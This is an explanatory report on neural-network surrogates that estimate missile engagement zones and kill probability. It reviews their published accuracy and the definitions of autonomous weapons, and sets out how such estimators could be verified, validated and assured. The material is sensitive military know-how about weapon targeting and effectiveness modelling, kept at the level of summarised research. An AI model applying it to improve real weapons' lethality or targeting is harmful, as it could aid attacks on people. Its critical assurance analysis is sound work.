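# Assuring AI in weapon systems: engagement-zone estimates, autonomous targeting and human control

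## What is an engagement zone, and where does AI come in?

An engagement zone is the region in which a given weapon could hit a given target under stated conditions. Fighter pilots depend on it when deciding whether to launch a missile at an aircraft too far away to see. At that distance they have only their displays to go by, and a modern head-up display, a transparent panel in the pilot's line of sight, shows an estimate of the zone. Estimating the zone requires a model of how the missile flies, and researchers now train neural networks to replace that model because the networks run faster. Whether a pilot should rely on such a network is a question of assurance, which means justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably. That confidence is much harder to justify when a machine also chooses the targets.

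*Weapon Engagement Zone Maximum Launch Range Estimation Using a Deep Neural Network* (Dantas, Costa and colleagues, 2021) uses three distances to describe an air-to-air missile's engagement zone in its simplest form. The maximum range is the greatest launch distance at which the missile would reach a target that does not manoeuvre. A target that turns at all will most likely escape a missile launched from that far away. The minimum range is the distance the missile needs to activate its systems after launch. The third distance lies between these two and marks the boundary of the no-escape zone, the inner part of the engagement zone, where even a hard evasive manoeuvre is unlikely to save the target. Dantas and colleagues simulate one prescribed hard turn, and assuming a different manoeuvre would move this boundary.

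An engagement zone is the region in which a missile could reach an aircraft if the pilot fired now. "Launch acceptability region" and "dynamic launch zone" mean nearly the same thing. People also loosely call it a "kill zone", which wrongly suggests a blast area. Kill probability, the estimated chance that a launch destroys its target, is a separate quantity, and it can be low for a manoeuvring target well inside the maximum range. The US military also uses "weapon engagement zone" for a block of airspace in which one weapon system is normally responsible for dealing with air threats. Such zones divide work among defenders and have no direct bearing on how far a missile can fly.

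### Why the zone moves with the target

A missile's engagement zone changes with the speeds, altitudes and headings of the launching aircraft and the target. A toy case with invented numbers shows why. Its method comes from *Probabilistic Weapon Engagement Zones for a Turn Constrained Pursuer* (Stagg, Peterson and Weintraub, 2025), which takes the target's perspective and computes the regions that an uncrewed aircraft should avoid.

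A pursuer can fly 20 units before it runs out of range. Its target starts 25 units away and flies at half the pursuer's speed, so it covers 10 units while the pursuer covers 20. If the target is flying straight towards the pursuer, its projected position is then 25 − 10 = 15 units from the launch point. That is within the pursuer's range, so the target is inside the engagement zone. If it is flying straight away, its projected position is 25 + 10 = 35 units from the launch point, so it is outside the zone, although only its heading has changed.

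Checking only the final moment is sound when the pursuer is faster than the target and can turn freely, because a pursuer that could catch the target early could also stay with it until the end. Calculating the meeting points directly gives the same result. The pursuer would fly about 16.7 units to meet the incoming target and 50 to catch the outgoing one.

The same calculation gives the edge of the zone for any heading. The pursuer can reach an incoming target up to 30 units away, an outgoing one up to 10 units away, and one crossing at right angles up to about 17.3 units away. On a map, the zone for a given heading is a circle of radius 20, centred 10 units from the pursuer on the side the target is coming from.

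This toy model leaves out a lot. Stagg and colleagues add a limit on how sharply the pursuer can turn, so it first flies an arc and then a straight line, and the arc uses up some of its range. Air density, gravity and altitude would add further complications. Both models also assume that the target holds its course, though a real target has every reason to change it.

### Simulation, tables and surrogate models

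A real missile burns fuel, climbs, and slows as the air drags on it, so a formula as short as the toy model's can't describe its flight. Engineers simulate the flight, and the older approaches differ in when the simulation runs.

One way to estimate the zone is to run the simulation live. A computer takes the present speeds, heights and angles, simulates missile launches from various distances, and reports the greatest distance that still ends in a hit. The answer is as good as the simulation, but it takes time. Dantas and colleagues needed about seven hours to compute the maximum range for 50,000 sets of conditions on two server processors, or roughly half a second each. To draw the edge of the zone for one situation, they swept the target's bearing through 120 degrees in half-degree steps. Simulating those 241 bearings at the same rate would take about two minutes, and both aircraft would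 have moved by then. Better code would reduce the time (theirs was in R, a statistics language rarely chosen for speed), though a more faithful missile model would increase it.

The other approach is to run simulations in advance and store the results in a table. In flight, the computer finds the stored cases nearest to the present one and interpolates between them. Lookup is fast, but the table can become too large to compute easily. The missile model of Dantas and colleagues has seven inputs: the shooter's altitude, speed and pitch, and the target's altitude, speed, heading and bearing. With ten values of each, the table would have ten million entries, which would take about 58 days to simulate at half a second per entry. An eighth input with ten values would make the simulations take ten times as long.

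A coarser table needs fewer resources but gives larger errors between its entries. Suppose a table for the toy case stored only the limits for incoming and outgoing targets, 30 and 10 units. Interpolation for a crossing target, halfway between those headings, would give 20. The true limit is 17.3, so a crossing target at 19 units would wrongly appear to be in reach.

A surrogate model is a fast model, often a neural network, that engineers train to reproduce the output of a slow simulation. As with a table, they run the simulations beforehand, but the training cases do not have to fill a grid. Dantas and colleagues spread their 50,000 cases across the range of conditions, using a semi-random method that avoids clumps and gaps, and trained a single network on all of them. The network calculates a maximum range for any combination of inputs with little arithmetic, and in their tests its results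 agreed closely with the simulation.

Uncertainty about the pursuer strengthens the case for surrogates. Stagg and colleagues assume that the evading aircraft has inexact information about the pursuer's position, heading, speed and range. The straightforward method, Monte Carlo sampling, is to draw many random values for these unknowns and calculate the share of draws in which the aircraft would be inside the zone. A good estimate takes many draws, and a route planner must repeat this at many points along every path it considers. Stagg and colleagues try a neural network and two mathematical approximations as faster substitutes.

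A surrogate network is harder to inspect than a table. Each entry in a table is a simulation result that an engineer can look up and run again. A network's weights don't correspond to particular results, so an engineer can only judge whether the network is right by checking its outputs. AI's role in the engagement zone is curve-fitting, with the network taking seven numbers as input and returning one distance.

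### Four tasks that the word "AI" runs together

Public argument about "military AI" often groups that curve-fitting with drones that find and attack targets on their own. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to this and distinguish between software that processes intelligence, software that nominates targets, software that steers a weapon over the "last mile" after it has lost contact with its operator, and systems that run an entire engagement themselves. They argue that a fair criticism of one does not always apply to another. For a single missile shot, a slightly different four-part division is more useful.

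*Estimating the zone* means computing from positions and motions how far away a launch would work. The input does not show what the object is, so an airliner and a bomber on the same track at the same speed would get the same estimate.

*Identifying the target* means establishing that the object is a hostile aircraft and that attacking it would be lawful. Sensors and software can help, but context, intelligence and orders also contribute.

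*Deciding to fire* depends on both of these and on much else, including whether force is needed at all. Holding fire can be right even when a target is in range and correctly identified.

*Guiding the missile* comes after launch. The missile that Dantas and colleagues simulated carries its own seeker, which tracks the target without outside help once the missile is close enough.

Automating one task implies very little about the others. Homing missiles steer themselves without human input in their final seconds, which is more independence than a range estimator ever has, yet a person may have chosen the target and launched the missile. Errors in these tasks also have different consequences, since a wrong range usually wastes a missile or an opportunity, while a wrong identification can kill people who were never a legitimate target.

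Systems that combine these tasks range from pilot displays to autonomous weapons. The right-hand column below follows the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), better known as Directive 3000.09.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | Who selects the target | US category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot display | Shows the estimated zone | Pilot | Not autonomous |
| Cueing | Points out possible targets to the operator | Operator | Semi-autonomous |
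| Automatic fire timing | Picks the moment to fire at a chosen target | Operator | Semi-autonomous |
| Homing after launch | Steers to the chosen target | Operator | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised engagement | Selects and attacks while a person can step in | Machine | Autonomous |
| Unsupervised engagement | Selects and attacks with nobody able to step in | Machine | Autonomous |

As the third row shows, a weapon system can choose when to fire and still count as semi-autonomous, so long as an operator has picked the target. The US distinguishes semi-autonomous from autonomous weapons by whether an operator or the machine selects the target.

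### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Under the directive, a weapon system is autonomous if, once activated, it can "select and engage targets" without further action by an operator. It is still autonomous if an operator can override it. A semi-autonomous system engages only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. Such a group can be a particular flight of enemy aircraft but not a model of aircraft, so a weapon set to attack anything of a certain type is autonomous.

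The other definition that matters internationally comes from the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), the UN treaty under which states discuss these systems. Its Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems (GGE on LAWS) keeps a working draft, the *Rolling text* (2025). It provisionally characterizes such a system as a combination of weapons and other technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator stepping in to perform those tasks. A system can still fit this description if a person set the target's parameters beforehand, which brings the draft close to the American treatment of target types.

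An engagement-zone aid on its own meets neither definition. It takes a target that a person or another system has already selected and returns a distance. It does not identify or select targets, and it cannot engage them. The pilot still has to fire the weapon and can ignore the aid when doing so.

But both definitions apply to whole systems, and an aid can become part of one. If the pilot is replaced with a program that picks a track, reads the estimate and launches, the result is an autonomous weapon system, even though the estimator's code is unchanged. Dantas and colleagues built their network to supply range estimates to programs of this kind, simulated pilots that fly and fight without a human, though only inside a computer exercise. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, goes further and proposes treating the targeting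 software as a weapon system in its own right, whatever drone or missile delivers the force. Even on that view, the weapon would be the whole chain that fuses sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike, and a range estimate would be one part of it.

The same hardware can also belong to different categories depending on how an armed force sets it up. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius drones made by the US company Anduril. They can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone, and the company has marketed them as having an operator who supervises. In a 2023 interview, its chief executive described tighter control, in which the operator makes the final decision on each target. The boundaries between categories are also unclear. Suppose a commander approves an attack on a particular formation of tanks,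 but the tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive 20 minutes later. The article finds no clear answer in the directive on whether the drones may search for the tanks one by one.

Both texts may change. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) still used the existing review requirements as its working example on 23 September. The CCW wording is still provisional, and the UN talks of November 2026 left open whether any future measures would be legally binding (CNA, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026).

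### Assurance, verification and validation

Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that a system will behave acceptably in its intended use. The standard is deliberately lower than perfection. The Department of Defense directive calls on developers to minimize failures, by which it means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission. The mission requirement matters because a weapon that never fired would cause no unintended engagements but would be useless.

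Current US policy uses "assurance" more loosely. It is one of four pillars of the June memorandum, and Small Wars Journal (2026) summarizes that pillar as ensuring that AI is "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". In engineering, assurance means the grounds for believing that a system has these properties, so a reliable system may still lack assurance if nobody has yet established that it is reliable.

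Engineers gather those grounds through verification and validation. Verification establishes whether a system meets its specification. Validation establishes whether it is fit for its real use, which includes whether the specification was the right one. For example, if a surrogate model's specification is that the network must match the simulation to within one unit, verification compares the two over many cases. Validation has to establish whether the network's estimates are accurate enough for the real missile.

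In the toy case, suppose the simulation gives the pursuer a range of 20 units and the network reproduces the simulation without error. Verification succeeds, and an incoming target at 25 units is inside the estimated zone. But if the real missile flies only 16 units, the target covers 8 units in that time and ends up 17 units away, just out of reach. The shot misses because the simulation overstated the missile's range, which is a failure of validation. Validation can also fail on the human side, for example if the display shows the correct maximum range but pilots mistake it for the no-escape range.

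The directive requires both verification and validation but defines neither, and it does not always distinguish between them. One clause calls for testing to "verify and validate" that the AI is robust according to design requirements, but checking against design requirements is usually considered verification alone. Elsewhere the directive requires trials in realistic conditions against an adversary who adapts, which amounts to validation.

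Both kinds of evidence eventually go out of date. Wood and Hamilton point out that armed forces have good reason to retrain their models on new battlefield data, but that small changes to the data or the training process can change a model's behaviour in ways that are hard to trace. They add that testing one version can take longer than building the next.

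## How does a neural network estimate an engagement zone, and how accurate is it?

Researchers train a surrogate network on simulated launches and then measure how closely it reproduces other simulated launches. The published networks have small average errors on this test, although the errors are much larger in a minority of cases. There are almost no public comparisons with real missiles.

### Training an estimator

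The 2021 study by Dantas and colleagues shows the usual method, which the same Brazilian group has largely followed since. The team first chose which conditions to simulate, with pilots setting limits for each of the seven inputs. Both aircraft, for example, fly at 1,000 to 45,000 feet and at 400 to 600 knots. A network trained within these limits will still estimate a range for an aircraft at 50,000 feet, but the estimate is unsupported because the training included no aircraft that high.

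The team then drew 50,000 combinations of conditions by Latin hypercube sampling. To draw five altitudes, for example, a program divides the altitude range into five equal bands and picks one value at random from each. It does the same for the other inputs, then combines the values at random into five sets of conditions. This covers the range of each input evenly without a full grid of cases. An earlier thesis by B. M. Birkmire (2011) used a full grid, which required 222 million simulated launches.

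Spread over seven inputs, 50,000 points are about as dense as a grid with fewer than five values per input, so the network has to interpolate between them. Interpolation works where the range changes smoothly with the conditions and less well where it changes abruptly.

For each combination, the simulation gave the maximum range. Headings of −180 and +180 degrees are the same direction but far apart as numbers, so before training the team replaced each heading with its sine and cosine. This slightly improved the network's performance.

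Training adjusts the network's weights in small steps to reduce the gap between its output and the simulated range. The team minimized the average squared gap, which penalizes a few large misses more heavily than many small ones. They used 80% of the cases for training and kept 20% for a final test. To check that the result did not depend on a lucky split, they also divided the training cases into five parts and trained five times, holding out a different part each time. They stopped training when the error on the held-out part had not improved for 20 rounds, because a network that trains for too long starts to memorize its examples.

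A test on held-out simulations is a form of verification. The test cases come from the same missile model as the training cases, with the same limits and data cleaning, so a mistake common to both sets will not show up in the score.

### The 2021 range estimator

The mean error on the held-out cases was 0.58 nautical miles (about 1.1 kilometres), compared with an average maximum range of 13.13 nautical miles. The root-mean-square error, which gives more weight to large errors, was 1.10 nautical miles. The mean error ranged from 0.52 to 0.71 nautical miles across the five training runs, so how the data was split made little difference.

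Dantas and colleagues also report an R² of 0.99. R² compares the squared errors with the spread of the true values. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the network does no better than always giving the average. The maximum ranges in this data had a standard deviation of 8.58 nautical miles, so a root-mean-square error of 1.10 nautical miles gives an R² of 1 − (1.10/8.58)², or about 0.98, close to the published figure.

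Much of that high score comes from how widely the ranges in the data vary. If the same errors occurred in cases whose ranges had a standard deviation of only 2 nautical miles, R² would fall to 1 − (1.10/2)², or about 0.70, although the network would be no less accurate. A pilot facing a particular target needs to know the likely error in miles, which R² does not measure.

The figures also depend on which cases the team removed beforehand. Some were combinations that pilots considered unrealistic, such as an aircraft at 1,000 feet firing at a target at 45,000 feet. The team also removed cases because of their results. Simulated maximum ranges reached 40.87 nautical miles, but the team dropped every case above 33.28, the cut-off set by a standard statistical rule for outliers. They also dropped cases with a maximum range below 1.08 nautical miles, the distance the missile needs to activate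 its systems.

Removing unrealistic combinations is easy to defend, and an aid could check for them in flight. It is harder to justify removing cases because of their results. The long ranges were correct outputs of the simulation, and an aid cannot easily recognize such cases in flight, because the range is what it has to estimate. The data also contained no cases in which no shot would work, so the network had no examples from which to learn that answer. The published error reflects neither gap, because the team removed these cases from the test data as well.

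### From range to kill probability

A maximum range is of limited use against a target that turns, so Dantas, Costa and colleagues (2025), in *Poker*, trained models to estimate kill probability. They called the result PoKER (Probability of Kill Estimation Rate). They simulated 10 million launches, which took about 40 days, varying the target's distance and reaction as well as the speeds, heights and angles. Each simulation gave the missile's closest approach to the target, and a separate calculation converted that distance into a kill probability.

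The best of the team's 50 neural network designs had a mean error of 2.33 percentage points and a root-mean-square error of 7.20. It clearly beat a polynomial formula and also beat boosted trees, a method that builds many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. The team's statistical test did not find the lead over boosted trees significant, but the test compared only five training runs, and its score was the highest possible because the three models finished in the same order every time.

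Two of PoKER's inputs are how far the target turns after the launch and how long it waits before turning. Nobody can observe either at the moment of firing, but in the simulated tests the network receives the true values. The mean error of 2.33 points was therefore measured with the target's reaction already known. An aid in real use would have to assume a reaction, and a wrong assumption would add error that the published figure doesn't include.

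The team worked with military experts to develop the assumption that the target turns as far away from the launcher as it can, after a delay of 15 to 30 seconds that depends on its orientation, with random variation of about 5%. An independent group of experts then judged whether the target's behaviour in several simulated engagements matched their experience, a procedure known as face validation. Their agreement makes the assumption plausible, but it is weak evidence of how opposing pilots would behave.

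An estimate could be far off if it is based on a wrong assumption about when the target reacts. Suppose, as an invented example, that the kill probability is 80% if the target reacts late and 30% if it reacts early. If half of all pilots react early, the aid should display 55%. An aid based on the assumption that targets always react late will display 80%, even if its network reproduces the simulation perfectly.

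The team also left out how hard the target turns, because in their data it correlated with how far the target turns. The network therefore gives the same estimate for gentle and hard turns through the same angle, which may explain some of its remaining error. Dantas and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs further empirical validation and propose refining the target's behaviour with data from training launches in live exercises or virtual simulations.

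### What the averages hide

The mean error gives every mile or percentage point of error equal weight. The root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error, gives large errors more weight. The ratio of the root-mean-square error to the mean error shows roughly how unevenly the errors are distributed. It is 1 if every error is the same size, and √(π/2), or about 1.25, if the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero. A higher ratio means that a minority of cases have errors far above the average.

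| Estimator | Mean error | Root-mean-square error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum range, neural network (2021) | 0.58 nautical miles | 1.10 nautical miles | 1.9 |
| PoKER, neural network | 2.33 points | 7.20 points | 3.1 |
| PoKER, boosted trees | 5.04 points | 10.82 points | 2.1 |
| PoKER, polynomial | 11.52 points | 17.21 points | 1.5 |

PoKER's neural network has the smallest mean error and root-mean-square error of the three models, but the highest ratio of root-mean-square error to mean error. Compared with boosted trees, it cuts the mean error by more than half but the root-mean-square error by only a third. Most of the improvement came in cases where the errors were already modest.

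The two averages do not determine how large the worst errors are. PoKER's figures are consistent with a network that is wrong by 32 percentage points in one case out of 20 and by less than 1 point in the rest. They are equally consistent with a network that is wrong by 50 points in one case out of 50 and by about 1.4 points in the rest. A pilot using the second network could occasionally see a 70% chance of success when the simulation gives 20%. The published errors for the 2021 range network are consistent with one estimate in 20 being wrong by 4.7 nautical miles, which is more than a third of the average maximum range.

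Neither average shows whether the estimates tend to be too long or too short. Overestimates lead to wasted missiles and underestimates to missed opportunities. These may not matter equally, but training on squared errors treats them as if they do. An assessor would therefore want the full spread of errors, separated into overestimates and underestimates, and a breakdown by conditions. The breakdown would show whether large errors are scattered at random, which is a minor problem, or all occur in a common type of engagement, which is a serious one.

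### Errors that cluster

*Real-Time Surface-to-Air Missile Engagement Zone Prediction Using Simulation and Machine Learning* (Dantas, Geraldo and colleagues, 2023) does give a breakdown by conditions. Its models estimated the maximum range of two undisclosed ground-launched missiles, one medium-range and one long-range, from three inputs: the target's height relative to the launcher, its speed, and its aspect angle (its orientation relative to the launcher). The target flew straight and level and never reacted.

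The team first fitted a simple polynomial to 3,000 simulated cases per missile. Many estimates were wrong by more than 10%, mostly at aspect angles of 144 degrees or more. So the team divided the angles into five sectors, four of them 9 degrees wide, and simulated 5,000 cases in each. It then trained separate models for each sector and others that covered all angles.

Errors still varied greatly between sectors. For the long-range missile, the neural network's mean error was below 0.3% in the two sectors above 162 degrees, but 14.2% in the sector from 0 to 144 degrees, which covers most of the possible orientations. Uneven sampling may be part of the reason, since that sector is 16 times as wide as each of the others but had the same number of cases, so its examples were much further apart. A single average over all angles would not have shown how much larger the error was in that sector.

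Which model was best also depended on the error measure. For the medium-range missile over all angles, a random forest, which averages many decision trees, had a mean error of 4.4%, against 7.3% for the neural network. But the network had a lower root-mean-square error, 1.29 nautical miles against 3.40, because it avoided the largest misses in miles.

The random forest's accuracy for the long-range missile looks too good. When trained on all 25,000 cases, the forest had a root-mean-square error of only 0.21 nautical miles. A forest trained only on the widest sector had an error of 2.98 nautical miles in that sector. Since the sector makes up about a fifth of the full test set, the first forest's error there could be at most about 0.46 nautical miles, even though it had no more examples from the sector to learn from. An assessor would want to rerun this comparison before relying on it.

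The trained models' speed advantage is clearer. The team's simulation took about 34 seconds to estimate one maximum range, while every trained model took less than a hundredth of a second.

### Zones for an aircraft to avoid

Stagg and colleagues represent an aircraft's uncertainty about each of its pursuer's properties, such as range or turning ability, as a bell curve around a best guess. They compare four ways of using these curves to estimate the probability that the aircraft is inside the engagement zone.

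Monte Carlo sampling is the reference method, but its accuracy improves slowly with the number of draws. With 1,000 draws, an estimate of a 5% risk has a standard error of about 0.7 percentage points, and reducing that error tenfold takes 100,000 draws. The method also works poorly with gradient-based route planners, which improve a route by following small changes in risk. When the route shifts slightly, the share of draws that put the aircraft inside the zone usually stays the same, and when it does change, it jumps, so the planner has no gradient to follow.

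The linear method replaces the zone calculation with a straight-line approximation around the best guess and gets a probability directly from it. The quadratic method adds curvature, and neither method needs training. The neural network takes 14 numbers describing the aircraft, the pursuer and the uncertainty, and returns a probability. It learns from examples already worked out by Monte Carlo sampling, so most of the computation happens before use.

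Stagg and colleagues compared the three fast methods with Monte Carlo sampling in 500,000 cases. The planning times below are averages over four routes and are relative to the linear method.

| Method | Mean error | Largest error | Planning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | Reference | Reference | Not used for planning |
| Linear | 6.6 points | 91.6 points | 1.0 |
| Quadratic | 5.7 points | 85.2 points | 1.2 |
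| Neural network | 0.09 points | 4.5 points | 1.2 |

The linear method's error was below 2 points in more than half of the cases, but its largest error was 92 points, enough to make near-certain danger look safe. In one example that the team mapped in detail, both approximations had their largest errors near the pursuer's tightest turning circles, where the zone has sharp edges that a smooth approximation cannot reproduce. Both approximations also became less accurate as uncertainty grew. The network stayed accurate, although Stagg and colleagues warn that it can perform poorly far from its training data.

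Their table also has a column labelled root-mean-square error, but its values are smaller than the mean errors, which is mathematically impossible. The values are consistent with mean squared errors instead. Their square roots are about 11.6 points for the linear method, 8.9 for the quadratic and 0.16 for the network. These are roughly 1.6 to 1.8 times the mean errors, so these methods too have a minority of large errors.

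Stagg and colleagues next used each fast method in a route planner with a risk limit, and measured the highest actual risk along each route by Monte Carlo sampling. With a limit of 5%, the highest risk was 0.1% on the quadratic method's route, 2.1% on the linear method's and 5.6% on the network's. The linear and quadratic methods were too cautious at this limit and produced slightly longer routes. The network's routes came closest to the limit in all four tests, but slightly exceeded it in two. The linear method's routes had a lower peak risk than the network's at every limit, although the paper concludes that the network gave the "shortest and safest" routes.

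The network's overshoot of 0.6 points is small, but it is about seven times the network's mean error. Some of the overshoot may occur because the planner checks the risk only at certain points along the route. Another likely reason is that a planner searches for the shortest route the model allows, which favours places where the model underestimates the risk. The average error on random test cases can therefore understate the error on the routes a planner chooses. All of these routes come from a single two-dimensional scenario with one pursuer, so the size of the effect in other scenarios is unknown.

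In a later paper, *Interception-Driven Inverse Reachability for Engagement Zone Construction*, Stagg, Peterson and colleagues (2026) use geometry instead of a neural network. They assume that the pursuer could launch from anywhere inside a bounded region, and draw a zone large enough to allow for every possible launch point. In the earlier toy case, the pursuer had a range of 20 units and could reach an incoming target up to 30 units away. If its launch point could be up to 3 units from the assumed position, the worst-case zone would have a radius of 23 units, and the limit for an incoming target would be 33 units.

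An aircraft outside such a zone is safe as long as the assumptions hold, which is a stronger claim than a low average error. However, staying outside the zone can require a longer route. In 1,000 simulated trials, the initial safe route took about 15% longer on average than the best route for an aircraft that knew the launch point exactly. The trials used the same assumptions as the method, including a single pursuer with a known maximum range and a flat, two-dimensional world, so they did not test what happens when a pursuer flies further than expected.

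### The missing comparison with live launches

None of the five studies compares its estimates with live launches. Their error figures compare one calculation with another, so they would not reveal whether a simulation overstates the missile's range. The studies also leave out errors in the radar measurements that a real aid would receive as inputs, and none tests whether pilots make better decisions with the display.

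The Brazilian group acknowledges much of this. In 2021 Dantas and colleagues suggested using more advanced missile models for more reliable results. For PoKER, they list further simplifications, including that both aircraft behave ideally and that weather and missile wear are ignored. They have published their code, but outsiders cannot fully reproduce the results without the classified data. Companies and governments seldom publish their work on engagement zones, so they may have made the missing comparison in private.

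Live test data are scarce even for the AIM-120 AMRAAM, the main long-range air-to-air missile of US fighters. In its fiscal year 2024 review, *AIM-120 Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM)*, the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) warned that upcoming tests might have few or no full-scale targets, and that no stand-ins exist for many modern threats. Testers must therefore rely more on simulation, but the same shortage of realistic targets deprives them of the flight data they need to validate it.

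The problem goes back several years and affects more than one missile. In 2020 DOT&E asked the AMRAAM programme to correct deficiencies in its modelling and simulation. In 2025 DOT&E found that the Navy had made limited progress in collecting data to validate the simulation of another missile, the AARGM-ER, which attacks radars. DOT&E also noted that year that range safety, security, cost and logistics constrain live testing.

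The nearest public example of the missing comparison involves a simulator without a neural network. *AIM-9X a modeling simulation success story*, published in 2001 by the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a research centre that advises the Pentagon, describes a digital simulation of a heat-seeking air-to-air missile. The missile's developers built the simulation, which ran the missile's actual flight software. According to IDA, it could reproduce live-fire results "with high confidence". A network trained on a simulator of that quality would have more reliable training data, but someone would still have to check the network itself against the launches.

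Such evidence applies only to the version of the missile that was tested. DOT&E noted that developers changed the AMRAAM's software and firmware so much during the tests that ended in 2023 that some of the early tests no longer represented the final version. A later software upgrade "significantly" improved the missile's range, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs* (2026), though officials have not disclosed by how much. A network trained on simulations of the older version would still pass its original held-out test, but it would underestimate the upgraded missile's range.

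## Can an engagement-zone estimate be assured?

Engineers can assure parts of an engagement-zone estimate today. They can show that a network agrees closely with its simulator, and they can add a safety margin with a known average success rate. To show that the simulator matches the real missile, they need live launches, and few programmes have enough of them. Past data cannot show that an opponent will keep behaving as the model assumes.

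The usual way to organize such evidence is an assurance case, a structured argument that links a safety claim to the evidence for it. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out that such cases come from fields like aviation and nuclear power, where the same input produces the same output and engineers understand how each component behaves. Generative AI often meets neither condition, and there may be no agreed right answer to check its output against. A range network is easier to assure. Its weights stay fixed after training, so the same seven inputs always give the same distance, and the simulator supplies a reference answer for any case.

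An assurance case for a range estimator needs at least these claims:

- Engineers know which errors are dangerous and have set limits on them.
- The network matches the simulator within those limits.
- A safety margin covers most of the remaining error.
- The simulator matches the real missile.
- The estimate still holds when an opponent behaves differently from the simulated targets.

### Which errors are dangerous?

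Whether it is worse for an estimate to be too high or too low depends on its use.

| Estimate | If it is too high | If it is too low |
|---|---|---|
| Own maximum range | The missile falls short | The pilot passes up a shot that would have worked |
| Own minimum range | The pilot passes up a close shot | The missile reaches the target before its systems are active |
| Enemy's maximum range | The aircraft takes a needlessly long route | The aircraft flies within the enemy's reach |

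A missile that falls short is wasted and may land where nobody meant it to go. For a defender, an estimate that is too low can be the worse error. If the display wrongly shows an attacker as out of reach, the crew may hold fire and lose their only chance to stop it.

No single safety margin suits both firing a missile and avoiding an enemy's. If an air force used one network to time its own shots and to plan routes around similar enemy missiles, it would have to shorten the estimate for the first purpose, because an overestimate could lead a pilot to fire from too far away, and lengthen it for the second, because an underestimate could lead a pilot to fly within the enemy's range.

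Engineers can meet this claim today, because it depends more on a decision than on a technique. Someone responsible for the mission has to decide how many missed opportunities are as bad as one wasted missile, a judgement that training on squared errors leaves out.

### Proving things about a network

The closest civil precedent is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for uncrewed aircraft. Its designers worked out the best advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of about 2 gigabytes. Researchers then compressed the table into 45 networks that together need less than 3 megabytes. Each network takes five numbers describing the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, and scores five possible pieces of advice: carry on, turn gently left or right, or turn sharply left or right. Like a range network, each network is a compact substitute for a more cumbersome calculation.

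Earlier testers had run 1.5 million simulated encounters with the system. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *Reluplex* that this could not rule out a fault at some input between the ones tested. They instead used formal verification, which proves a statement about every input in a region. An engineer writes down a property that the network should have, and a program searches the region for an input that violates it. The program finds a counterexample, proves that none exists, or runs out of time.

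The search is hard because each neuron in these networks passes on a positive value unchanged but replaces a negative value with zero. For any given on-off pattern of neurons, the network reduces to a linear formula, which is easy to check. But 300 neurons have 2³⁰⁰ possible patterns, far too many to try one by one.

A verifier can prove a property of a network without testing every input. In a simple example, a network has two neurons and an input x between −1 and 1. One neuron passes on x when x is positive, the other passes on −x when x is negative, and the network's output is their sum. An engineer wants to prove that the output never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so bounding them separately only proves that the output is at most 2. The verifier therefore splits the input range at zero. In each half, one neuron contributes zero, so the output is at most 1. These two calculations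 prove the property for every input in the range. The best current tools combine this kind of splitting with a more refined way of bounding the neurons.

In 2017 the method worked but was slow. Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that, for distant and much slower intruders, the score of the "carry on" advice should stay on the favourable side of a threshold. They proved this for 41 of the 45 networks in about four and a half days of total computing time, but the checks on the other four timed out. For another property they found an input on which a network disagreed with the original table, and they planned to retrain that network. A further property failed on 35 networks, but the team later decided that the behaviour was acceptable, because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The error in that case was in the property, and a verifier cannot detect that an engineer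 has specified the wrong property.

Verifiers are now much faster. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that three tools settled all 186 standard ACAS Xu checks within the limit of 116 seconds per check. The tools proved that the property held in 139 checks and found counterexamples in the other 47.

Some of the competition's other tasks resemble range estimation more closely, because the network returns a quantity instead of choosing an option. Collins Aerospace, an aviation company, supplied networks that estimate how long an aircraft component will last. The tools checked whether the estimate moves in the right direction when an input changes and whether it stays within an expected range. Seven tools settled all 62 checks. Another set used networks that estimate quantities for computer systems,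 and many of its properties were limits on the prediction error. The best tool proved all 194 properties.

Networks with many inputs are still hard to check. In a set of 60 checks chosen partly for their difficulty, all on image classifiers, the best tool settled 63%. A range network has seven inputs, compared with thousands for an image classifier, so present tools should be able to check a range network of modest size.

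Verifiers can be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools in the competition gave at least one incorrect result or reported a violation without a valid counterexample. An early, unfinished tool produced most of these, but the overall winner had one too. An assessor should therefore run at least two independent verifiers. Rounding matters less, because an error of a ten-thousandth of a mile in a range estimate does no harm. Many verifiers treat arithmetic as exact while real computers round their results, but this changes only answers that lie almost exactly on a limit.

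### What the proof should be about

The most useful property to prove about a range network is that its output stays within, say, one nautical mile of the simulator's for every input. This is hard to write down precisely enough for a verifier, because the proof would have to cover the simulator as well. ACAS Xu had a finished table to serve as the reference, but a missile simulator is a program that steps through an entire flight.

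Engineers can get round this by simulating selected points and bounding how much the range can change between them. In the earlier toy case, the pursuer can reach an incoming target up to 30 units away and an outgoing one up to 10 units away. Between those headings, the maximum range changes by less than 0.2 units per degree. If engineers calculate it every 2 degrees, every possible heading is within 1 degree of a calculated one, and its true maximum range is within 0.2 units of the calculated value. If a verifier then proves that the network's output stays within 0.3 units of the calculated value for all headings within 1 degree of each calculated one, the network's error cannot exceed 0.5 units at any heading.

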